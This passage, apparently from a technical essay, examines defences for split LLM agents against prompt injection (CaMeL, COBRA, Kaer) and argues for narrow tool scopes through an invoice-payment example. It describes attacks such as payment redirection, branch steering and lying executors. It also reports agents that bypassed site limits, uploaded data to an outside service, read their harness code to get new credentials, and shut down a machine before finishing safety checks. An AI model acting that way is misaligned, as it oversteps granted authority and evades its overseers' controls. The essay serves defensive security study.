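3. The privileged model asks for a payment to `$VAR2`. The controller fills in the number just before calling the payment tool.

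The privileged model never reads text the attacker wrote. It may see only answers chosen from a fixed list, because code can check that nothing else came through. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use this to search a folder for the month's invoices. A separate model reads each file and returns only yes or no, so the most an attacker can do with a malicious file is have it counted as an invoice, which they could also do by sending a fake invoice.

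Willison called his solution "pretty bad" because it would be complicated to build and less pleasant to use. Two years later, he learned of another flaw from a Google DeepMind paper. The quarantined model still reads the attachment, so an injection can make it return the attacker's account number. The privileged model then orders a payment to `$VAR2` without seeing its value.

### CaMeL's labels

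The DeepMind paper introduced CaMeL, which keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it. For the invoice, the program might be:

```
message    = search_email("Harlow Paper", "March invoice")
attachment = read_attachment(message)
invoice    = ask_reader("Find the amount, due date and account", attachment)
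supplier   = look_up_supplier("Harlow Paper")
if invoice.account == supplier.account:
    schedule_payment(invoice.amount, invoice.due_date, supplier.account)
```

Here `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model, which must return its answer in a fixed format. This model can be small and run on the company's own computers, in which case the provider of the planning model never sees the invoice.

As the program runs, the interpreter labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor to CaMeL, explains that the labels record a value's sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy allows or denies the call based on the tool, the arguments and their labels. A sensible policy for `schedule_payment` would require the account to come from the supplier record.

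The account number on the invoice enters the program inside `attachment`, labeled as coming from an outside email. When the quarantined model extracts the number, the interpreter puts the same label on `invoice.account`. The program can compare this number with the one on record because a comparison moves no money. The payment uses `supplier.account`, so the policy allows it. If the planner had written `invoice.account` in the last line by mistake, the policy would have denied the payment or asked a person to approve it, even if the injection had fooled the quarantined model.

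The amount is harder to check because it appears only in the invoice. A policy that accepted amounts only from trusted sources would block legitimate invoices too. The company could set a maximum or compare the amount with a purchase order, but someone has to write and maintain such rules for every tool. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden.

The interpreter can also miss the influence of untrusted data on a choice. Suppose the company has two accounts on file for the supplier, and the program switches from the first to the second if the attachment contains a request to do so. If there is no request, the program uses the first account, which keeps its trusted label even though the attachment's contents determined the choice. Peters-Gill and colleagues credit *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how information flows through agents, with identifying this gap.

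### What CaMeL costs in finished work

In most later tests, CaMeL blocked attacks, but how much useful work the agent could still do varied widely. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's developers, tested it in multi-agent systems on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. It lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

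Most of the failures came from committing to a program too early. A result would show that the task needed another action, but the program had no line for it. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, which the program then used without detecting the mismatch. For example, an invoice agent asked to pay another month's bill could pay February's instead.

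These experiments used no policies on values, so they measured only the loss from fixing the program. Zhang and colleagues added policies that required important arguments, such as amounts and recipients, to come from trusted fields. Across five models, the attack success rate fell from 17.0% to 1.3%, but success on tasks without an attack fell from 95.3% to 13.3%. Much of the protection in this test may have come from the agent stopping before it made the calls that the attacks target, because attacks would have succeeded only about 2.4% of the time if they had fallen in proportion to finished tasks. The test is also unusually hard for CaMeL, because the attacks target values that the agent can learn only while it works. Progent's rules had stopped nearly all the attacks on AgentDojo, but here they lowered the attack success rate only to 15.4%, because the altered calls used tools that the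 task needed.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on a different set of attacks. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor, a defence that detects and removes injections, let 7.5% of the attacks succeed but kept task completion at 90%. A company might reasonably prefer PromptArmor for sorting email and CaMeL for moving money.

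The design also has to suit the tools. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL for agents that run shell commands and found no clear reduction in attacks, though it limits that conclusion to its own adaptation.

### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

Protecting each part of a split agent separately doesn't protect the whole. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL. A user asked it to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack, and the researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator's program was unaffected, but it put the summary into its instructions for the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole message as a request from its user. The planner then wrote a program with an extra line that sent the applicants'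 details to the attacker.

The same thing could happen if an invoice orchestrator told the payment executor, "Pay this invoice," and pasted in the text of the attachment. Multi-CaMeL addresses this by splitting each handoff into a message that contains instructions and a separate set of variables that contains anything that came from a tool. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner never sees the contents of the variables. Typed handoffs only partly solve this, because a free-text field such as "reason for payment" could still carry an injection to the next model.

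On an adapted version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separately protected agents had crossed a handoff in this way. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered success by a further 3.2 points on average, a small drop compared with the one caused by CaMeL itself.

### Plans with branches

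A planner that can't see results can still prepare for several possible ones. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a program with a branch for each situation it predicts, such as a cookie banner covering the page. A quarantined model answers questions about the screen, and the interpreter uses the answers to choose a branch.

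These programs average 213 lines and 40 branches, and roughly half of their paths never run. CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo average 52 lines and about four branches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 109 tasks without the defence. With the defence, it completed 28% of those tasks on the first attempt and 57% when allowed five attempts. The five-attempt figure is a poor guide to how well an agent would handle payments, because it can't safely try a payment five times.

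Attackers can also influence which branch a program takes. Suppose the invoice program has a branch for suppliers that have changed banks, which pays the new account given in the attachment. A fraudster can redirect the payment to their own account by making the quarantined model report that the bank has changed. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and demonstrated it with an advertisement disguised as a cookie banner. They had left out CaMeL's policies, because a click does different things on different pages and a policy can't easily distinguish between them.

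*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) restores the policies in another form. Its system, COBRA, checks the web requests that the clicks produce. Before the agent reads anything, a model lists the sites, operations and values that each branch may use. The bank-change branch could then permit an email to the supplier's known address but no payment. On 74 attacks designed to test this problem, the earlier system failed 87.8% of the time, hardly better than an ordinary ReAct agent at 90.5%. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the full test, including these 74, and wrongly blocked 4 of 138 legitimate runs.

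The accuracy of the limits depends on the model that writes them. In a check of 30 cases, the model got 28 right, made one too strict and one too loose. The remaining difficulty is predicting what a task will require before the run starts. On a general test of computer use, with up to five attempts per task, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of tasks as a ReAct agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. Merging five plans into one before the run helped. Of 55 tasks that had needed between two and five attempts, 27 succeeded on the first attempt with a merged plan.

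### Replanning without reading the evidence

Eventually, something happens that no branch of the plan covers. If the supplier has moved its billing to another company, a planner that can't see the supplier's last email lacks the information to write a useful new plan. A planner that reads the email can adapt, but a fraudster could have written it. That risk is serious because, as the PEAR experiments suggested, a misled planner generally does more damage than a misled executor. Automatic retries can also leak information. When a policy blocks a call, CaMeL tries again, and the pattern of failures can reveal something about the hidden values.

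In *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026), an executor that can't finish its step picks a reason from a fixed list, such as "endpoint access denied" or "information not found". The planner sees only that reason and trusted information, such as the original request and the current plan. It can then change the unfinished steps in seven ways, including retrying a step, giving it to another executor and adding a new step. Code checks that the new plan uses only the capabilities the user allowed, and a limit on the number of repairs prevents endless replanning. The executor also records what it has found so far, but only the same executor sees these notes, if it gets the step again.

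The researchers tested Kaer on 14 tasks, each with an obstacle that a plan couldn't anticipate, and ran each task five times. In separate runs, they swapped the file-reading executor for a malicious one. The table gives the results with GPT-5.6 Sol. ControlValve is an earlier defence that restricts replanning with rules written before the task starts.

| System | What the planner sees after a failure | Tasks completed | Attacks blocked |
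|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | The executor's full reply | 91.4% | 35.0% |
| Kaer with written reports | The executor's own explanation | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Kaer | A label from the fixed list | 64.3% | 92.3% |
| ControlValve | The full reply, with limits on what it may do next | 54.3% | 69.8% |

Replacing explanations with labels blocked more attacks on all three models in the study. The effect on task completion is less certain, because GPT-5.6 Terra completed slightly more tasks with labels than with explanations (65.7% against 60.0%). Kaer solved the same eight tasks on both GPT models, and most of the other six required a fact that an executor had discovered, usually the location of some data.

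A fixed list also doesn't stop an executor from lying. The malicious executor could falsely report that it lacked a capability, and in 23% of trials this led the planner to give the work to the executor the attacker wanted. It could also do nothing and report success, which worked in 34% of trials against Kaer but never against Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads every reply. Hiding results from the planner therefore protects it from untrusted data but also prevents it from checking the executors' work. Adding a separate model to check each result raised the share of attacks blocked from about 87% to 96.8% on both GPT models, in runs where the malicious executor always reported success.

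In the invoice example, if the payment system is down, a label is enough, because the planner only needs to know that it should try later or use another route. A branch works for a change of bank, which any company can expect. Neither a label nor a branch suits the new billing company very well, and the simplest answer may be to ask someone.

### Asking a person

Kaer asks the user before a new plan can use a capability outside the original permission. As with other permission prompts, the user may approve the request out of habit. If the request repeats an explanation from the attachment, it also lets an attacker address the user directly.

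If the plan needs an important value that no trusted source can supply, COBRA's planner asks the user for it before the agent reads any outside data. For example, it would ask which account to pay, and the user would have to name the account rather than just click "OK". In 20 of 22 test cases with a missing value or permission, COBRA asked before acting. It asked no unnecessary questions in 11 cases where the request was already complete.

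In a follow-up on 11 tasks, COBRA finished 10 when a simulated user supplied the missing value. When the user instead gave permission to use the record on file, it stopped without finishing any, because it still couldn't confirm that the record was trustworthy. No attack succeeded in either case. The method relies on the person having a better source than the agent. If an employee copies the account number from a fraudulent invoice, COBRA will treat it as trusted. For a new supplier with no record, the employee has to phone a number that didn't come from the invoice.

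## The argument for narrow tool scopes, premise by premise

A phone call to the supplier protects one value in one payment. Narrow tool scopes are meant to protect every step, by giving each component so little authority that it can't do much damage even when an attacker fools it. The argument for them has five premises:

1. Every component will sometimes attempt an action nobody wanted.
2. The authority a component holds at that moment limits the harm it can do.
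3. A limit enforced outside the model holds whatever the model decides.
4. Developers can draw scopes tightly without blocking too much useful work.
5. Combining the parts doesn't restore the authority that the developer denied to each of them.

If all five are true, narrow scopes reduce expected harm at an acceptable cost.

### Actions nobody wanted

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unwanted behaviour by Claude: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions on data, and getting past the limits of its own web tool. The cases Anthropic had found did very little real-world harm. Anthropic then narrowed Claude's tool scope by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says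 Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

An agent can take such actions without an attacker. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) describes a year of running Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and fixes faults in cloud systems. In one test, the agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the public internet and uploaded the screenshot there. The screenshot was only a test image, but it could have held a customer's data.

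One could object that serious cases are now very rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a scan of about 481 million transcripts that found four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and no others as severe. Newer models also resist attacks well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside test in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running with an extra automated check.

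These rates depend heavily on the situation. Only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts showed enough sign of internet access for Anthropic to examine them further. By contrast, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. Neither figure helps much to predict how an invoice agent will behave.

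The 720 failed attacks don't show that the risk is zero either. If 0.4% of such attacks worked, there would still be about a 6% chance that 720 independent attempts all failed. The evidence is weaker still because these attempts were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios, and the testers had optimised the attacks against an older model. Attackers can also raise their chance of success by trying repeatedly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports a success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 on one benchmark of about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapt to the model's responses.

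The argument requires only a small rate of unwanted actions. If a company's agent pays 1,000 invoices a month, one per run, and takes an unwanted action in one run out of 10,000, the company has a 70% chance of at least one unwanted action in a year.

### Harm within the scope

Let p be the chance that a run includes an unwanted action, and let H(S) be the worst harm a component could do with tool scope S. Then the expected harm from such actions is at most

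p × H(S)

Narrowing the scope lowers H(S). But the bound has to cover everything the component can do in a run, not just its worst single call. With a limit of $5,000 per payment, an executor that can make 100 payments can still send $500,000 out of the account.

The bound also does not ensure that a permitted action is right. Suppose the company has two approved suppliers, Harlow Paper and Harlow Packaging, and the lookup returns the wrong one. The payment is under the limit and goes to an account on record, so no rule about approved accounts would stop the wrong company from getting the money.

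Microsoft had a case of this kind, which it calls "Right authority, wrong action." Its agent was supposed to complete five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine (shutting it down and releasing its resources). When the logging service went down with two checks left, the agent should have stopped and asked for help. But its memory held an earlier case in which deallocating had been safe, so it deallocated the machine anyway.

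Microsoft currently lets the agent read freely, requires a person to approve every change and blocks deletions. It is building a separate guard that would check each change's operation, target and supporting evidence, and let low-risk changes through. For the invoice, the guard might require a fresh record showing that the supplier's name, account and invoice number belong together. That would catch the mix-up between the two Harlows only if the guard has a better source than the lookup that caused it.

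Some harm also remains after an agent loses the access that allowed it. Microsoft's agent once found a password or key that a customer had left in its code. The agent quoted the secret in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. Revoking the agent's access to the code afterwards would not have removed the secret from the report or the memory.

The formula treats p as fixed, but narrowing a scope can make unwanted actions more likely. The agent uploaded the screenshot because it had no image tool, and some of Claude's unintended actions were ways around a restriction. The models that switched to over-privileged tools mostly did so after an ordinary tool had failed. A narrow scope with gaps may therefore be worse than it looks, because the restriction gives the agent a reason to look for them.

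### Limits outside the model

Microsoft learned this in an early test, when the temporary credential that let the agent use GitHub expired. The program around the agent was supposed to decide what access the agent had, but it was stored on a disk the agent could read. The agent read the program's source code, worked out how the program logged in, and asked a researcher to complete a new login. It then saved the new credentials for reuse.

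Microsoft now runs the program that sets policy and fetches credentials separately from the code the model writes, which runs in a small virtual machine with no network access except through a proxy. The agent can install software and run any code inside the machine. When a tool there needs to log in, it receives a handle that is useless on its own instead of a real credential. The proxy exchanges the handle for a real credential only if the handle hasn't been used before and the request comes from the right tool call, goes to the approved destination and performs the approved operation.

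An internal exercise at Anthropic shows why such limits can't be left to the model. A researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 tries. The request came from the user, so the model had no obvious reason to refuse it. Blocking the outgoing connection, or keeping the credentials out of reach, would have prevented the leak whatever the model did.

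But a limit can work as designed and still allow something the developer meant to prevent. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, could contact only approved internet domains, including Anthropic's own. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to the attacker's account on Anthropic's domain. The filter allowed the upload because the domain was approved. Anthropic now checks whose account each request uses.

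Sometimes the intended limit isn't in place. In the four incidents from the transcript scan, Claude was told in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Microsoft found that blocking an action in one tool left it possible through another, and that an MCP server could expand what its tools did after Microsoft had approved the server.

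Leftover credentials are a similar weakness. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes "orphaned instances", which are executors that keep running after the component that started them is shut down. If a manager cancels the invoice task but the payment executor still has its login, the payment can go out anyway. The paper adds that revoking a permission mid-task has to interrupt the agents using it, because a check at the start will miss the change. A credential that expires after one payment limits this problem even if nobody revokes it.

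So the premise holds only if the limit is correct and covers every route to the same effect. That is hard to achieve, but relying on the model's judgment is still worse. When Anthropic fixed the upload problem, the fix applied to every later request, however persuasive the malicious file. Anthropic also found that standard isolation software held up well, and that the failures were in the parts it had built itself.

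A second model that reviews each action offers a different kind of protection from narrow tool scopes, even though it runs outside the agent. It lowers the chance that an unwanted action gets through, but any action it wrongly approves can do as much harm as it would have without the review.

### The useful work that tight scopes block

Tight limits can leave an agent almost as capable when the steps are predictable. Agents did about as well on AgentDojo with Progent's rules as without them. A limit can even let an agent do more without asking permission. Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that let it read files and write to the project folder but blocked the network by default. Permission prompts fell by 84% because fewer actions needed a person's approval.

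Narrow scopes are harder to set for open-ended work. If a manager asks an agent to find out why paper costs have risen, nobody can list the necessary files in advance. CaMeL, which also commits to a plan early, lost a fifth of the maintenance tasks on average. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure it for every new capability.

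People are poor at judging a long series of requests, which is a problem for the obvious solution of starting with a narrow scope and having the agent ask for more. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. To test whether users were reading the prompts, the company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

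Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own code. The drop during long sessions is harder to dismiss on these grounds.

People also remove limits that annoy them. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let any command run without asking, and another 43% had done so for programs such as Python, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. A slightly wider scope that people still keep after a few weeks may therefore be safer than a tight one they switch off.

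Having a model review the requests reduces these interruptions, but the model makes errors. An earlier version of auto mode wrongly blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands and missed about 17% of overeager actions. If the errors are independent, a 0.4% rate means that a session of 200 harmless commands has a 55% chance of at least one being wrongly blocked. When a command is blocked, Claude can often find another way to do the work, but after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

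In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constant prompts but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent evidence on prompt injection and would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to harmful tools or data.

It may help to ask people about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may need changes more often. A split agent already has a plan to show them. For the invoice, a person could approve the supplier and the maximum amount once, and code could make the executors keep to both. But Microsoft warns that if a person approves only the plan, "everything after it runs unchecked", so this works only where code can check the steps that follow.

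### The confused deputy

Even if every component has a suitably narrow scope, the system as a whole may not. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, which sold computer time. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

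The compiler was acting for two parties, the company and the user, and had no way to specify whose authority it was using to write the debugging file. Hardy's solution was capabilities, which give a program the right to a file together with its name. The user could then have passed the compiler only rights the user already had.

An orchestrator is in much the same position as that user. It may have no bank login, but if it can call the payment executor, it can cause a payment. If it can call every executor, it effectively has their combined authority. This matters because it also reads the executors' replies, some of which contain text from outside sources. Anthropic warns that a system may trust a subagent's output more than a raw web page because the output came from "us", even when the subagent is only repeating the page.

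*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested whether the name shown beside a subagent's answer affects which answer the orchestrator follows. Across 16 agent systems, the orchestrator still acted on a risky answer 72.0% of the time when something contradicted that answer.

The usual remedy is to make authority shrink at every handoff. An executor should be able to do only what both the original request and its own scope allow:

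authority for this call = authority of the request ∩ authority of the executor

In Surapani and colleagues' example, the user wanted only a summary of invoices, so this rule would have stopped the finance sub-agent from paying them, whatever the orchestrator told it. Microsoft applies a similar rule to its shared agent, whose environment can narrow a caller's authority but never widen it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) would require a cryptographic record that traces each component's authority back to a person. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) uses signed tokens valid for one task, and *DelegateGuard* (2026) ties delegated authority to a stated purpose.

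The rule helps less when the request includes the dangerous action. If a user asks the agent to pay Harlow Paper, the call to the payment executor is legitimate, but a misled orchestrator can still get the amount wrong. Agents that can create other agents could also bypass the limits, because a component without permission to pay could start a new one that has it. To prevent this, the program that starts agents must not give a new agent more authority than its creator has.

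### Permissions that combine

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that least privilege is not enough for agents because it examines permissions one at a time. The paper proposes a way to find dangerous combinations of permissions before anyone runs the system.

It starts with a tree of the organisation, with the whole company at the top and individual files and accounts at the bottom. The distance between two actions on different resources is

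d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the lowest part of the tree that contains both resources, and F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 for how sensitive they are. In his example, with F at 1.75, two resources in different parts of the finance department are 0.055 apart. A finance resource and an engineering resource are 0.219 apart, and resources on opposite sides of the company are 0.875 apart. An agent whose actions are far apart can cause trouble across more of the company.

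Parisel then draws a link from one agent to another if the first can affect the second, either by writing something the second reads or by sending messages, and if the distance between their relevant actions reaches a threshold the company has chosen. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it can do itself plus everything that agents further along the links can do:

E(U) = A(U) ∪ A(V₁) ∪ A(V₂) ∪ …

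The analysis raises a warning when either the agent that approves an action or the agent that performs it can influence the other. In the invoice example, suppose one component approves payments by reading a summary that the payment executor wrote. The payment executor could then get its own request approved by writing a misleading summary, even though neither component can pay without the other. A third warning covers links between parts of the company that are supposed to stay separate.

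The method is a theoretical worst-case check, illustrated with an invented example and not tested by experiment. A link means only that one agent might influence another. The formulas also set the distance between an agent with no actions and any other agent to zero, so an orchestrator that has no tools and only sends messages would drop out of the graph at any threshold above zero. To keep it in the graph, someone has to list "call the payment executor" as an action. The general idea is still useful because a developer can ask what each component could get the others to do, as well as what it can do alone.

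### An executor that sees only one step

Splitting can also remove a safeguard that a single agent has. Suppose a criminal asks a split agent to collect the names of a company's customers, write a letter about a change of bank account, and send it to them. Each executor sees only one step, which looks like an ordinary office task. A single agent that had read the whole request might recognise the fraud and refuse.

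*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Jones and colleagues showing that people can combine individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that none of the models would reliably complete alone. Narrow tool scopes don't address this, since every tool call is one the executor should be able to make. Some component has to check the whole request, and the planner is the natural choice. But if a user splits the request across several sessions, the planner won't see all of it either.

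In their main experiment, which used honest requests, Srinivasan and colleagues asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so treating only the 27 patients needed to meet the safety goal would bring the average to $1,445. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose which one to give up.

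A single agent usually wrote programs that caught more sepsis cases than those written by a team of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's detection rate was 59 percentage points lower, which means about 16 or 17 more missed patients out of the 28 with sepsis. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only 1 and 5 points with two other Claude models. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models (3 points). A team's result on one task is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on another.

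The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. The table shows each change's average gain over the basic team across the models, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught. The last column gives the gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing.

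| Change | Gain over the basic team | Gain not explained by the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| One agent in charge of safety | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The gain from the group chat was not statistically significant. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system. Combining a safety lead with a specification was the most reliable remedy on both programming tasks, although it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the recommender. A similar combination also worked best when teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

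The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the remedy. The three behaviours are only correlated with the outcome, and on the recommender that correlation was consistent for just one model. All the models were Claude models, and the researchers chose tasks where earlier work had already found a gap.

These results complicate the argument for narrow tool scopes. The programmers shared one workspace and could edit its files, so only their instructions kept them to their own part. They often left a problem alone even though they had the tools to fix it. Enforced scopes would also stop any programmer that tried to fix someone else's part. The safety lead worked partly because it had permission to change any file in the project.

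One compromise would be a component that can read everything and stop the task but do nothing else. In the invoice example, it could hold a payment but not make or redirect one. An attacker who fooled it could delay a legitimate payment, which does much less harm than stealing one. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test a lead with such limited powers, and stopping wouldn't be enough on a task like theirs, which requires repairing the program.

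### Drexler's open agencies

The idea that separate, bounded roles make AI safer is older than most of these systems. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler (2023) proposed an "open agency", in which some models suggest plans, others criticise them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps. Each task has a limited budget and deadline, and people can read the plans because the models have to pass them to one another. Drexler was objecting to the common picture of advanced AI as one powerful agent with its own goals and secret plans.

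Drexler expected separate roles, small steps and independent checks to make "imperfect alignment techniques more effective and failures less catastrophic." His argument doesn't require perfect models, and it applies even if one very capable model fills every role. It is close to the argument for narrow tool scopes, but its concern is long-term safety.

Readers objected that such an agency might be too slow or expensive to compete with a single agent, as the coordination overhead of today's split agents suggests. A more basic objection was that a system can behave badly even when each of its parts behaves well. One reader gave the example of parts competing for a larger budget. Another replied that independent models would expose one another's deception, because their disagreements would leave a record that people could check.

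*Aligning AI Teams* gives the objection some support. The agents in its teams weren't competing or deceiving anyone, yet the teams did worse than one of their agents working alone. That the reviews failed also counts against relying on critics, though not decisively, because Drexler wanted diverse critics and all the agents in those teams ran on the same model.

### Where the argument is strongest

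There is strong evidence that agents take unwanted actions, and a strong case for enforcing limits outside the model, provided that the limits are correct and cover every route to a restricted action. A narrow scope limits harm almost by definition, but this is only useful if the worst action it permits is much less harmful than the worst a broader scope would allow. The task determines whether developers can define tight scopes without much effort and whether the parts of the system stay limited when they work together.

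A rough calculation shows how much the task matters. A narrow scope pays for itself when

p × (harm under the broad scope − harm under the narrow scope) > cost of the extra denials

The invoice agent takes one unwanted action per 10,000 runs. Suppose such an action could cost $200,000 with full access to the bank account and $5,000 with a limited payment tool. The narrow scope then saves up to $19.50 per invoice. If it wrongly blocks 2% of invoices and each takes $30 of staff time to sort out, it costs 60 cents per invoice. For an agent that answers questions from public web pages and has no credentials, the worst harm might be $500, so at the same rate of unwanted actions, preventing all harm would save at most 5 cents per question. If tight limits blocked one question in ten and each blocked question cost $20 to answer another way, the limits would cost $2 per question.

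The invoice result depends on how much damage unwanted actions usually do. If a typical one did only a hundredth of the worst possible damage, the narrow scope would save an average of about 20 cents per invoice, which is less than the 60 cents it costs. A company might still want it, because losing $200,000 once could be much worse than paying 60 cents many times.
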